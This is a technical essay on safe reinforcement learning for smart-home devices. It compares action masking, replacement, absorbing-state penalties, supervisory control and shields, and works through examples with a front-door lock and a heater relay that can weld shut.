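Mudgerikar and Bertino tested Jarvis on 214 hand-crafted violations drawn from earlier research, and it detected all of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Jarvis forbids any transition it has not recorded often enough, and even an empty table, which permits nothing, would detect all 214.

Researchers thought up the 214 violations, so the set may include few that resemble a household's routine, and those are the ones Jarvis is most likely to miss. Even with a perfect score, its miss rate in homes could therefore be above 1.4 per cent, which would be the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence if the 214 were a random sample of the violations that occur there.

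Tests must measure false alarms as well as detection. Jarvis correctly distinguished 99.2 per cent of user-defined benign anomalies and malfunctions from real violations. In a home with ten such anomalies a day, the remaining 0.8 per cent would cause a false alarm roughly every twelve days, which most people could probably tolerate. The figure does not cover sensible actions that the table forbids because nobody performed them often enough, such as locking the empty house by phone.

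Mudgerikar and Bertino also used data from real homes to test three goals: lower energy use, lower energy cost and a better temperature. They report "significant advantages" over the devices' normal behaviour on these goals, and over unconstrained reinforcement learning in safety and security. Neither comparison shows how much energy the restrictions waste, though they must waste some in many homes. If the residents never turn the heater off before going out, for example, the agent is not allowed to either, even though this would be an easy way to save energy. Mudgerikar's doctoral thesis, *Building the Intelligent IOT-EDGE*, examines this balance by varying how far the agent explores safe and unsafe states that bring a benefit.

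### Moves nobody made, and habits nobody should have

Unlocking the door in a fire is rare but necessary. Representing it requires adding a smoke reading to the small home's state, which doubles the number of states to 72. If no fire breaks out during the learning phase, the 36 states with smoke never occur, and every action in them gets null, even waiting. The agent would then have no permitted action in a real fire. The residents could rehearse by pressing the alarm's test button and unlocking the door, but with a threshold of 5 they would need six rehearsals in each of the 18 states that combine smoke with a locked door, or 108 in total.

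Faults cause the same problem. Twelve of the original 36 states have a stuck heater. If the residents send 34 "heater off" commands during the learning phase, one for each time they turned it on in the count table, and the heater jams once per hundred commands on average, there is a 71 per cent chance that it never jams in those four weeks. If it never jams, all 84 state-action pairs with a stuck heater get null. People can still turn a key or pull a plug by hand, so the harm depends on how much they have come to rely on the agent.

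The opposite error is permitting a dangerous habit, as with the smoke alarm and the frying pan. An intruder who controls a device during learning could also get harmful moves recorded as safe.

Written rules would correct much of this. The alarm rule removes "alarm off" from the count table, and the front-door rule justifies adding "lock" for the empty house. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani require the moves in the learning phase to comply with the rules, but the user has to ensure that they do. A program could check this more reliably, because every recorded pair contains the state and the action. The counts would then be used only for moves that no rule covers, where a mistake is more likely to be inconvenient than unsafe.

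### Generalising from examples with FastLAS

Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani want to shorten the learning phase by starting from existing rules and generalising them. They suggest using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples, and in particular FastLAS, a program Bertino helped develop. According to *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026), the user supplies background knowledge, examples and a "language bias", which limits the form the rules can take.

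Suppose the examples are the 61 unlock commands from the count table and one command that the user refused, to unlock the door while the house was empty. Three candidate rules are:

- allow "unlock" if someone is awake, the heater is off and the alarm is on
- allow "unlock" if someone is awake
- allow "unlock"

The shortest rule fails because it would allow the refused command. The other two fit, and FastLAS selects the shorter of them, "if someone is awake". That rule extends the permission from one state to all six in which the door is locked and someone is awake, including those with a jammed heater, so it fills some of the gaps that counting leaves.

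But without the refused command, the rule "allow unlock" would fit all the examples, and the agent could unlock the house while it was empty. A record of what residents did contains no examples of what they must not do. Someone has to supply those examples by refusing requests or writing down prohibitions.

Real records also contain mistakes. *Inductive Learning of Declarative Domain-Specific Heuristics for ASP* (2023) describes how FastLAS can attach a penalty to each example and look for the rules with the lowest total penalty for unexplained examples. This lets it ignore an occasional mistake, but it can also ignore a single example of unlocking the door in a fire unless the user gives that example a high penalty.

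FastLAS is fast because it does not list every possible rule. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) explains that FastLAS instead computes a much smaller set that is certain to contain one of the best solutions. The original version of FastLAS could not invent new concepts, so a concept such as "this device lets people into the house" had to be in the background knowledge. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani call such knowledge critical. With it, a rule learned for the front door could also apply to a new garage door.

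### Another home, another hour

The same rules could be used in another home. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani propose selecting the rules that match the new home's devices and then running a short learning phase there. The system would keep the rules that the residents' actions confirm, discard the others, and generate new rules for actions that none of them covers. Owners could share rules through a community site like WikiHow.

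Discarding every unconfirmed rule would defeat much of the purpose of borrowing rules. A short learning phase will almost never include a fire, so the system would discard the rule about unlocking the door in a fire, which is the sort of rule a new home most needs to borrow. It would be safer to discard only rules that the residents' actions contradict, and to ask the user before discarding those.

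Adding information about time to the state, as Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest, would let Jarvis distinguish unlocking the door at 8 a.m. from unlocking it at 3 a.m. But it would also leave fewer observations for each state. If the state includes the hour, the 61 unlock commands average about 2.5 for each hour of the day, which is below the threshold. Only the hours when people usually come and go would reach it. The agent would then be unable to unlock the door for a resident who comes down at an unusual hour. To avoid this, the learning phase would have to be longer or the threshold lower.

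### Trying commands in an emulated home

A system can also judge an unfamiliar command by its consequences. *CommandFence*, by Xiao, Jia and colleagues, describes software that intercepts commands from smart-home apps, runs them in an emulated copy of the home, and blocks them if they could lead to harm. This method requires a definition of harm, but not knowledge of which commands are normal. Xiao and colleagues define harm with a list of 19 cases, each with a risk level from 0 to 3. Lights left on in an empty house are level 1, a possible loss of privacy, and an unlocked door in an empty house is level 3. The last case assigns level 0 to everything not listed.

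CommandFence uses Q-learning with risk in place of reward, so its neural network learns to find the most dangerous continuation. After emulating each command, it also emulates the human activity (cooking, showering, sleeping, leaving or coming home) that should lead to the greatest future risk. It blocks the commands if any resulting state reaches the risk threshold. For example, opening a window with the security camera off may be harmless while someone is awake at home, but becomes a risk if that person goes out.

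Xiao and colleagues installed 38 sensors and devices in two flats in turn, had three volunteers live in each for a week, and recorded 232,315 states. In tests on 4,000 of these states, the network judged 86.3 per cent correctly. It recognised 98.3 per cent of the most dangerous states but only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones, so nearly one harmless state in four would trigger a false alarm.

A short script that applies the 19 cases generated the correct answers. By that standard the script makes no mistakes, so the network is useful only for looking ahead. A simpler program might do that too, because with five human activities, a sequence of three commands has only 5³ = 125 possible combinations, and a computer could try them all.

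CommandFence flagged all 17 of the faulty apps that Celik and colleagues wrote for an earlier study, and seven of ten malicious apps. The other three malicious apps leaked information from the phone without affecting the home. ContexIoT, which like Jarvis relies on the user's past behaviour, had caught eight of the same ten, but it needs a long period of observation first. CommandFence also flagged 44 of 553 official SmartThings apps, and a manual check confirmed that 34 of the 44 could cause a risky state. The average delay was 0.17 seconds. Xiao and colleagues left changes in the environment, such as a room heating up, out of the tests because they could not build a home in which to control them.

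Jarvis forbids moves that it has not recorded often enough, whereas CommandFence allows anything that does not lead to a listed danger. CommandFence should therefore let the agent lock the empty house, which Jarvis's count table forbids. But its assumptions about what people might do next can make it too strict. Applied literally, the procedure would not let the agent unlock the door for a resident who is at home, because the resident might then go out and leave it open. In the app tests, a program took the human activities from each app's own code, which may be why so few apps failed.

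Emulation does not solve the fire problem either. Xiao and colleagues define their procedure only for a home that starts in a normal state. The list assigns the highest risk level to any fire outside the kitchen, whatever else is happening in the home. If CommandFence applied the procedure during such a fire, every command would lead to another state with a fire, so CommandFence would block them all, including the command to unlock the door.

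## What setting a transition's probability to zero does

Jarvis and CommandFence both stop a dangerous transition by refusing a command. An engineer could also give an unsafe transition probability zero by replacing the command with a safe one, ending the agent's run with a penalty, or editing the transition table to remove the bad result. All four methods set the same probability to zero, but the agent learns something different from each.

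The heater is a good test case. It contains a relay, an electrically operated switch that closes to start the heating. In the earlier example the heater jammed when the agent tried to turn it off. Suppose now that the damage happens at switching on: about once in a hundred uses, the relay's contacts weld together and leave the heater stuck on. If nothing else in the home changes during the step, the command "heater on" has these probabilities before and after each edit:

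| Model | Heater stays off | Heater on | Heater stuck on | Run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Action removed | – | – | – | – |
| Action replaced by "wait" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action sent to an absorbing state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad outcome deleted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Removing the action

The simplest edit takes "heater on" off the agent's menu. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this action masking. Let φ(s, a) be 1 if a safety check approves action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The masked policy is then

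π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′ | s), summed over all actions a′

An agent that picked among the home's seven actions at random would now pick each of the other six with probability 1/6 instead of 1/7. The rescaling changes only the agent's choice probabilities. The relay would still jam once in a hundred uses if the agent could use it. Jarvis's null entries work this way.

The mask must also apply in Q-learning's update, so that the maximum is taken over approved actions only. Because the agent never tries a forbidden action, a neural network's estimate of that action's value is a guess, and including it in the maximum could inflate the other estimates.

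Masking works well for unlocking an empty house, where almost every outcome is bad. For the heater, it prevents 99 good outcomes for every bad one. Krasowski and colleagues want hard guarantees, so they allow an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves a safe action to take next. Under that rule, a 1 per cent chance of a stuck relay rules out "heater on" just as a certainty would, so the house stays cold.

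A narrower ban may be a better compromise. The heater is off in 12 of the home's 36 states, and in eight of those the occupants are asleep or away. Banning "heater on" only in those eight states lets the agent start heating when someone is home and awake to unplug the heater. The relay can still jam, and the occupants could still fall asleep or leave after the heating starts.

### Replacing the action

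A controller can instead let the agent send any command and carry out a safe one whenever the check fails. Krasowski and colleagues write out how this changes the transition function that the agent experiences. If φ(s, a) = 1, it stays p(s′ | s, a). If φ(s, a) = 0, it becomes

p̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_r(ã | s) p(s′ | s, ã), summed over the safe actions ã

where π_r is the rule for choosing the replacement. The reward changes in the same way. If the replacement is always "wait", the row for "heater on" becomes a copy of the row for "wait".

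Replacing a forbidden action with a random allowed one can have odd results. Suppose the house is locked and empty, the heater is off, the alarm is on, and the check forbids "unlock" and "alarm off" but allows heating. If the agent sends "unlock", the controller picks one of the five remaining actions at random. Four of them change nothing. The fifth is "heater on", so an attempt to unlock the door starts the heater with probability 0.198 and jams the heater with probability 0.002. The probability of "door unlocked" is correctly zero, but the row now includes a small risk of jamming the heater, which the original command did not have.

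What the agent learns depends on which command the controller logs. If the log pairs the agent's own command with the result, "heater on" and "wait" end up with the same estimates because their results are identical, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. This does no harm while the replacement is running, but if someone switches it off after training, the agent may send "heater on". Subtracting a penalty whenever the controller replaces a command gives "heater on" a lower estimate than "wait". If the log instead records the command the controller carried out, the agent learns about "wait" and nothing about "heater on".

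Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone, with ten random starts per configuration. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and the penalty improved training further. Logging the executed command hurt PPO, an algorithm designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy. Because these tasks have continuous physics, a controller can also shift an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, which is not possible when the only choices are "lock" and "unlock".

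### Ending the run in an absorbing state

An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, add one such state, s†, to the agent's model and send every forbidden action there:

p̃(s† | s, a) = 1 if action a is forbidden in state s, or if s = s†

The forbidden action earns a negative reward, such as −1, and every later step earns 0. If the agent tries to unlock the empty house in the real system, a backup policy takes over and keeps the door locked, but the agent's training record shows a run that ended with a penalty.

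Wagener and colleagues prove that any negative penalty, however small, is enough to keep the best policy from ever taking a forbidden action, as long as every state with a forbidden action also has an allowed one. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that sticks to allowed actions can never get less than 0 from any point onwards, while a forbidden action brings less than 0.

The range of ordinary rewards matters because a forbidden command can become the best choice if they are too negative. Suppose an engineer uses the electricity bill as a reward of −0.1 a minute, with a discount factor of 0.99. Running the home forever then gives a total discounted reward of −0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −10, while a forbidden command gives −1 and stops all further negative rewards. The best policy is therefore to make a forbidden request, such as unlocking the door, immediately. Adding 0.1 to every ordinary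 reward fixes this.

The other condition can also fail. If the agent can reach a state where every action is forbidden, the rewards it collects on the way may outweigh the penalty at the end, and no single penalty is large enough for every such system. Tables with gaps create these dead ends, and Jarvis's table has such a gap if the heater never jams during the learning phase.

Wagener and colleagues avoid dead ends by judging actions relative to the backup policy. Their rule forbids an action only if its estimated risk exceeds the backup's by more than a threshold η:

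Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

Here Q̄ is the estimated risk and μ is the backup policy. The least risky action in a state always passes this test if η is zero or more. In a burning house, where CommandFence would block every command, this rule would still allow the least risky one, provided the risk estimates are right.

An agent trained this way learns to avoid forbidden actions, so its policy can run without the backup afterwards. If training finds a nearly optimal policy for the edited model, that policy is almost as safe as the backup. But the agent may miss a better policy that includes a forbidden action. Wagener and colleagues bound this loss by 2P / (1 − γ) plus any shortfall from imperfect training, where P is the discounted probability that the better policy would trigger the backup and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and P = 1 per cent, the first term is 2, out of a possible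 total reward of 100. In their simulated robot tasks, the method led to far fewer unsafe training runs than standard alternatives.

### How large the penalty must be

Wagener and colleagues penalise the forbidden action immediately, which requires a person or an estimate to identify it beforehand. Often an engineer can list only the harmful states. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The engineer can list the collision, but not the moment when braking became useless, because finding that moment requires knowledge of how the car moves.

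This edit makes the harmful state absorbing by setting the probability of every transition out of it to zero. It doesn't change the transition into that state, so the agent can still enter it. Once there, the agent stays and receives −C at every step. It must therefore learn to avoid the earlier mistake from a penalty that comes later. Discounting shrinks that penalty, so C must be large enough to still deter the mistake.

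Suppose the system is deterministic, meaning that each action has exactly one result, and that every reward lies between r_min and r_max. An action is unsafe if harm follows it no matter what the agent does next. Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the harm. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, which is worth

r_max (1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) − C (γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …) = [ r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

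After a safe action, the agent can stay out of harm for ever, and even the worst rewards along the way are worth r_min / (1 − γ). The agent is certain to prefer the safe action if the unsafe total is smaller than this:

r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ < r_min

Rearranging gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, one step a minute and γ = 0.99, C must exceed these values:

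| Longest delay before harm | γᴴ | C per step | Same penalty as one lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.904 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 1 hour | 0.547 | 0.828 | 82.8 |
| 8 hours | 0.008 | 123.5 | 12,348 |

The last column is C / (1 − γ), the discounted total of a penalty C applied at every step forever. In the second row, ten steps at the maximum reward are worth 9.56. A penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps later is worth 10.6 × 0.904, or about 9.56, so it just cancels the most that the agent could gain before the harm.

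Long delays are difficult to handle because they require much larger penalties. If a pipe freezes eight hours after the agent turns off the heating, the penalty has to be more than a thousand times larger than for a ten-minute delay. Raising the discount factor to γ = 0.9999 reduces the penalty needed for the eight-hour delay to about 0.05 per step, or a lump sum of 492.

Thomas and colleagues derive the same formula but count H in two different ways. Their assumption counts from the state that the unsafe action leads to, while their proof counts from the action itself, one step earlier. Anyone who measures the delay as the assumption describes should therefore add 1 to H. For a measured delay of ten steps, this raises the minimum penalty from 0.106 to 0.117, so a penalty of 0.11 would be too small. An agent that received 1 for eleven steps and then −0.11 at every later step would total about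 0.6, which is better than a safe action worth 0.

The experiments used four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward and must not fall over or, in one case, touch the ground with their head. The agent learned a model of the robot's movements, practised in it for ten steps at a time, and updated C from the rewards it had seen. It did as well as or better than the safety methods that learn without a model, with a fraction of the violations. The agent still committed some violations, partly because it has to move the robot to learn the model. Raising C by hand reduced them further but slowed learning.

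### Penalties in random systems

The derivation assumes that every action is either safe or unsafe, but "heater on" is neither, since it works 99 times in a hundred. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as unsafe if the chance of eventual harm is at least p, even with the best behaviour afterwards. They let q be the smallest chance that harm follows such an action within H steps. The denominator of their bound for C is then qγᴴ − p. But they note that q cannot exceed p, which makes the denominator negative, and for ordinary non-negative rewards no positive penalty then satisfies the inequality they started from. The difficulty goes beyond the algebra, because actions with risks slightly below and slightly above p incur almost the same expected penalties, so a modest difference in reward can always reverse their order.

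Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define safety differently. For them, a safe policy is one that makes the probability of harm as low as the system allows, even if that isn't zero. They consider tasks without discounting that always end, either in harm or in some acceptable state. The reward for reaching harm should then be below

min { R_min, (R_min − R_max) D / κ }

D is the task's "diameter", the largest expected number of steps before it ends. κ, which measures how much the agent's choices affect safety, is the smallest difference in the probability of a safe ending between two policies that are not equally safe. (Read literally, the paper's definition also compares equally safe policies, which would make κ zero in most systems.) The argument resembles the one for the deterministic case. A less safe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) D in ordinary rewards, and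 its probability of incurring the penalty is higher by at least κ.

In the smallest example, one action leads to harm in a single step and the other leads to the goal in two. Each step gives a reward of −1. Without an extra penalty for harm, the agent chooses the harmful action because it ends the task sooner. A penalty above 2 prevents this when the actions are reliable. As the actions' outcomes become more random, κ falls towards zero and the necessary penalty grows. For the same diameter, the penalty needed at κ = 0.2 is five times as large as at κ = 1.

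In the heater example, suppose the agent decides once a day for 30 days whether to heat. A heated day gives a reward of 1, an unheated day gives 0, and a jam gives −P and ends the run. Heating for one day is then worth 0.99 − 0.01P on average. If P is below 99, the best policy heats every day and jams the relay at some point with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. If P is above 99, the best policy never heats. No penalty leads the agent to heat on ten of the 30 days and accept a risk of about 10 per cent, because the trade-off is the same every day. If some days are much colder than others, a well-chosen penalty can limit heating to the colder days, but the designer still has to set the penalty first and find out afterwards how much risk the agent takes.

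The safe policy, by Nangue Tasse and colleagues' definition, is the one that never heats. Their formula produces this policy with a penalty of about 4,000, because D is 30 and κ is 0.01 × 0.99²⁹, or 0.0075. That penalty is 40 times more than necessary, which contradicts their claim that any smaller penalty would produce unsafe behaviour for every reward function. The formula is useful for finding a penalty that is large enough, but not the smallest one.

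Calculating D and κ requires knowing the transition probabilities, so the learning algorithm instead uses the gap between the agent's lowest and highest value estimates. This assumes that κ is 1. In random systems, the penalty grows as accidents lower the estimates. In a simulated grid with lava, the agent learned larger penalties as its movements became less reliable, but it also fell into the lava more often. In a harder navigation task, the method failed far less often than three standard algorithms but earned somewhat less reward. Learning the penalty from accidents is a poor choice for a real relay, because estimates that start at zero and never exceed 30 would give a first penalty below 30, far short of 99, and only further jams could raise it.

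### Deleting the bad outcome

The most literal reading of "set the probability to zero" is to find the entry for "heater stuck on", change 0.01 to 0, and rescale the rest of the row so that it adds up to 1 again:

p̃(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) / Σ p(s″ | s, a), summed over the allowed next states s″

if s′ is allowed, and 0 otherwise. For the heater, the entry for "on" becomes 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1. The agent may still use the heater, and the risk in the model is 0 per cent. In the house, 30 uses still carry a 26 per cent chance of at least one stuck relay.

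The edited row correctly describes what happens when the relay doesn't jam. An agent that plans with it assumes the relay never jams, so it ignores the penalty for a jam. In the 30-day example with a penalty of 200, the best policy is never to heat, which earns 0. An agent using the edited model heats every day and expects to earn 30, but it actually averages about −26. Jarvis's simulator has the same flaw, even though nobody edited a table, because its heater never jams.

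Deleting a transition affects the agent only where it uses the table, in planning or in a simulator. An agent that learns on the real heater encounters jams at the real rate, whatever number is in the table. The other edits can work on real equipment because a controller between the agent and the device can block a command, swap it, or mark the record. That controller cannot prevent a jam, which happens inside the relay.

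An engineer can sometimes bring the real probability close to zero by changing the equipment. With two independent relays in series, the heater sticks only if both weld. If someone replaces a welded relay before the next use, the chance per use falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so the table should contain 0.0001. The risk over 30 uses falls from 26 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

### What a controller can and cannot forbid

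Control engineers settled part of this problem with supervisory control theory before reinforcement learning became popular. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) studies systems that change state through separate events, such as a machine starting or a part arriving. A controller, called a supervisor, restricts these events so that only legal sequences occur. The theory divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones. *Supervision of DES* (Lima, 2002) lists faults and hardware limitations among the uncontrollable events.

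A rule is enforceable only if no uncontrollable event can break it. Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, give the formal condition. Let K̄ be the set of permitted histories, including unfinished ones. K̄ is controllable if, for every history s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event u,

if s followed by u can happen, then s followed by u is also in K̄

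They illustrate it with a robot that must avoid a danger zone. From location 1, the robot can move to location 4 and from there to its goal. But at location 4 a disturbance may push it into the danger zone, and the supervisor can't disable disturbances. It therefore has to disable the move from 1 to 4, even though that move is itself harmless. A different disturbance at location 1 pushes the robot to location 5, from which it can still reach the goal, so the supervisor lets that one happen. When the set of legal histories isn't controllable, the theory uses the largest part of it that is. Finding that part means working backwards from the danger, which may take many steps.

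The heater fits this pattern. "Heater on" is controllable and the weld is not, so a supervisor that must never allow a stuck heater has to disable "heater on", which is the first edit again. The zero on the command is an instruction that the controller can enforce by refusing to pass the command on, whereas a zero on the weld is a factual claim that relays don't weld.

The front door is a harder case. Suppose the rule is that the door must never be unlocked while the house is empty. The supervisor can't control when the last person leaves, so it would have to keep the door locked even while people are home. But it also can't stop them from unlocking the door by hand. If they do that and then leave, the supervisor could not have prevented the violation by withholding an earlier command. It therefore can't enforce any version of the rule that covers every history unless somebody changes the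 lock.

A classical supervisor cannot enforce the weaker rule, that the door must be locked within one step after the last person leaves, because it can only permit or forbid events, and forbidding events doesn't lock a door. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) studies supervisors that can also force certain events, such as an emergency shutdown. A forced event pre-empts everything else that could have happened at that moment, including uncontrollable events. A reinforcement-learning agent can likewise send "lock", but whether its command pre-empts anything depends on the equipment. For example, if a heater's relay has welded shut, a switch that cuts the mains supply can stop the heater, but another "heater off" command to the relay cannot.

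Liu and colleagues design supervisors for systems without a complete model, using records of observed behaviour and a list of sequences that engineers consider impossible, such as a machine producing output before someone turns it on. The supervisor must work for every system consistent with this information. Each sequence on the list rules out some systems, so a longer list makes a suitable supervisor easier to find. This makes it tempting to list sequences that can actually occur. If an entry is wrong, however, the real system may be among those ruled out, and the guarantee would then not cover it.

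### When the real system has extra transitions

In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when a model gives zero probability to transitions that can occur in the real system. They represent a fault as one or more of these transitions, add them to the model, leave the supervisor unchanged, and check whether the system can now reach a forbidden state.

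In one example, a machine puts finished parts into a buffer that holds one part. The supervisor prevents overflow by admitting a new part only when the buffer has space. In the added transition, the command to unload the buffer runs but the part stays where it is. The supervisor treats the buffer as empty and admits another part, and the buffer overflows. A welded relay can cause the same failure in the home. The agent sends "heater off", but the heater stays on. A controller that tracks only commands records the heater as off, and every later decision starts from the wrong state.

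Another example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some of them fatal. The model's safety rule allows an X-ray beam only when a turntable is in the right position. Shih and colleagues found that the rule still holds if the operator presses "enter" repeatedly. It fails if the operator can select electron therapy and remain at the mode-selection stage, which corresponds to the timing fault behind the real accidents.

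Even small systems have too many possible faults to check them all. The model of the machine and buffer has 7 of 108 possible transitions, so a fault could add any of the other 101, which gives 2¹⁰¹ combinations. Most of these transitions make no physical sense, such as a machine delivering parts it never received. Shih and colleagues therefore asked two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to list the plausible ones, and gave the lists to a program that checks all combinations exactly. For the machine and buffer, GPT-5.2 proposed 18 transitions, and the supervisor was robust to 15 of them together. Claude proposed 26, which make 67 million combinations, and the program did not finish within the 24-hour limit.

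Shih and colleagues then inspected the lists by hand to see how many of the proposed transitions were physically feasible:

| System | Feasible, GPT-5.2 | Feasible, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Feasible, on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and buffer | 16 of 18 | 14 of 26 | 13 |
| Therac-25 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 21 | 5 |
| Communication protocol | 10 of 16 | 60 of 168 | 5 |

They conclude that the short lists lead to results similar to those of a full analysis. But each list leaves out feasible transitions. For the Therac-25, the two lists together contain 6 + 8 − 5 = 9 feasible transitions, so GPT-5.2 missed at least three. For the communication protocol they contain 65, and GPT-5.2 missed at least 55. An implausible entry only wastes computing time, but a missing one is more serious because the exact check then doesn't cover that fault. Newer language models may produce better lists, but comparing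 two lists can only reveal omissions, not prove that a list is complete.

For the home, the first transition to add is one in which a "heater off" command leaves the heater running. If the controller tracks only its own commands, the check will fail. With a current sensor on the heater's supply, the controller could wait for a reading before recording the heater as off, so the same fault would lead to a warning instead of a wrong state.

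## Computing risk over many steps and blocking actions

Supervisory control theory forbids a step that is harmless in itself if an uncontrollable event could then lead to danger, and it finds such steps by working backwards from dangerous states. A shield can do the same for a reinforcement-learning agent. A shield that checked only the next state would let the agent unlock the front door for someone at home, although that person may then walk out and leave the house empty and unlocked.

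### Working backwards from the forbidden states

Suppose the rule is that the door must never be unlocked while the house is empty. A few assumptions make the example precise:

- Only the agent can turn the lock.
- People can go in or out only if the door was already unlocked when the step began. Anyone asleep has to wake up in one step before leaving in a later one.
- The bolt can't turn while someone is walking through the door, so a "lock" command fails during that step. Otherwise it always works.

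The heater and the alarm don't affect this rule, so the 36 states reduce to six combinations of door and occupants.

The calculation begins with W₀, the set of all states that the rule allows, and shrinks it round by round:

Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ with at least one action whose possible next states are all in Wₙ

The calculation ends when a round removes no states. Every remaining state has an action that is certain to keep the home inside the set, so the agent can obey the rule forever. A shield then blocks every action that might take the home outside the set. The calculation needs only the transition graph, because it treats a next state with a probability of one in a million the same as a likely one.

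| Door and occupants | Result | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, away | Forbidden by the rule | – |
| Unlocked, awake | Removed in round 1: someone may walk out whatever the agent does | – |
| Unlocked, asleep | Remains | "Lock" only |
| Locked, awake | Remains | All except "unlock" |
| Locked, asleep | Remains | All except "unlock" |
| Locked, away | Remains | All except "unlock" |

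The shield never allows "unlock". If the door is unlocked while everyone sleeps, the agent must lock it immediately. After that, it must keep the door locked forever, even when people inside want to get out.

The weaker rule, which gives the agent one step to lock the door after the last person leaves, doesn't have this effect. Its automaton enters "Waiting" when the house becomes empty with the door unlocked. The agent then sends "lock", which works unless someone comes home at that moment, in which case the door no longer has to be locked. Every state therefore has a safe action, so the calculation removes no states. The agent may unlock the door whenever someone is home, as long as it sends "lock" in every "Waiting" state.

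*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought these strict shields to reinforcement learning. Its algorithm builds a shield from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better. The main downside the paper names is that someone has to supply the model. Strict shields also block no more actions than necessary. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy that never risks harm never has an action blocked.

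In *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, Westley and Rens offer some evidence on how much looking ahead matters. Their method, ViGIS, first identifies which actions are acceptable, then lets an ordinary learning algorithm choose among them. One version uses known transition probabilities to calculate the chance that the next state violates a constraint. The other is trained in a simulator to predict violations both in the next state and further ahead.

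They tested both versions of ViGIS on a simulated taxi in a 10 × 10 grid with cliffs, crime, potholes and storms, where one move in five sends the taxi sideways. With zero tolerance for risk, the one-step version averaged 0.71 violations per trip and the version that looks ahead averaged 0.20. A cautious variant of Q-learning averaged 1.51. All the ViGIS violations happened at two corners where even the safest move had a 10 per cent chance of breaking a rule. Looking ahead probably helped by keeping the taxi away from those corners. If the taxi stopped when it had no safe move, violations fell to zero, but someone then had to rescue it. Ordinary Q-learning led to more violations than any of these methods but earned far more reward.

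In a second game, a robber had to avoid a guard who moved at random, and both versions of ViGIS had no violations. The benefit was smaller in a task with continuous physics, balancing a pole on a cart, where a neural network learned the predictions. ViGIS averaged 5.65 violations per trial, compared with 7.92 for the same kind of agent without it.

### Accepting some risk

Strict shields become useless when every useful action carries a small risk. Suppose the lock has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming. "Lock" might then fail in a "Waiting" state, so the calculation removes the "Waiting" states, and then the states in which someone is home and the door is unlocked. Once again, the door has to stay locked forever, even under the weaker rule.

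A shield can instead allow actions whose risk is low enough. Let Vₕ(s) be the highest probability of avoiding every forbidden state for the next h steps, starting from state s. V₀(s) is 1 for every allowed state, and Vₕ(s) is always 0 for a forbidden one. For the other states, the calculation works backwards one step at a time:

Vₕ(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′

Vₕ(s) = the largest Vₕ(s, a) over all actions a

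The risk of action a is 1 − Vₕ(s, a), where h is the horizon. This assumes the agent behaves as safely as possible after taking the action. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, the shield falls back to the one with the lowest risk.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed shields based on probabilities and tested them on the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) build on this work and usually compare each action with the safest one available. They allow an action if

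δ × (its risk) ≤ (the lowest risk of any action)

With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. A relative threshold like this always allows at least one action, so the shield needs no separate fallback. But it fails for the relay that welds shut once in a hundred uses. Waiting carries no risk of a weld, so the limit is zero and the shield never allows "heater on". Heck and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where every test system had a policy without any risk and a relative threshold blocked everything that a strict shield would block.

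Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, software that calculates the risk of every state-action pair before training and then masks actions whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Writing the model for this calculation usually takes expertise, so they also provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds that generate their own models.

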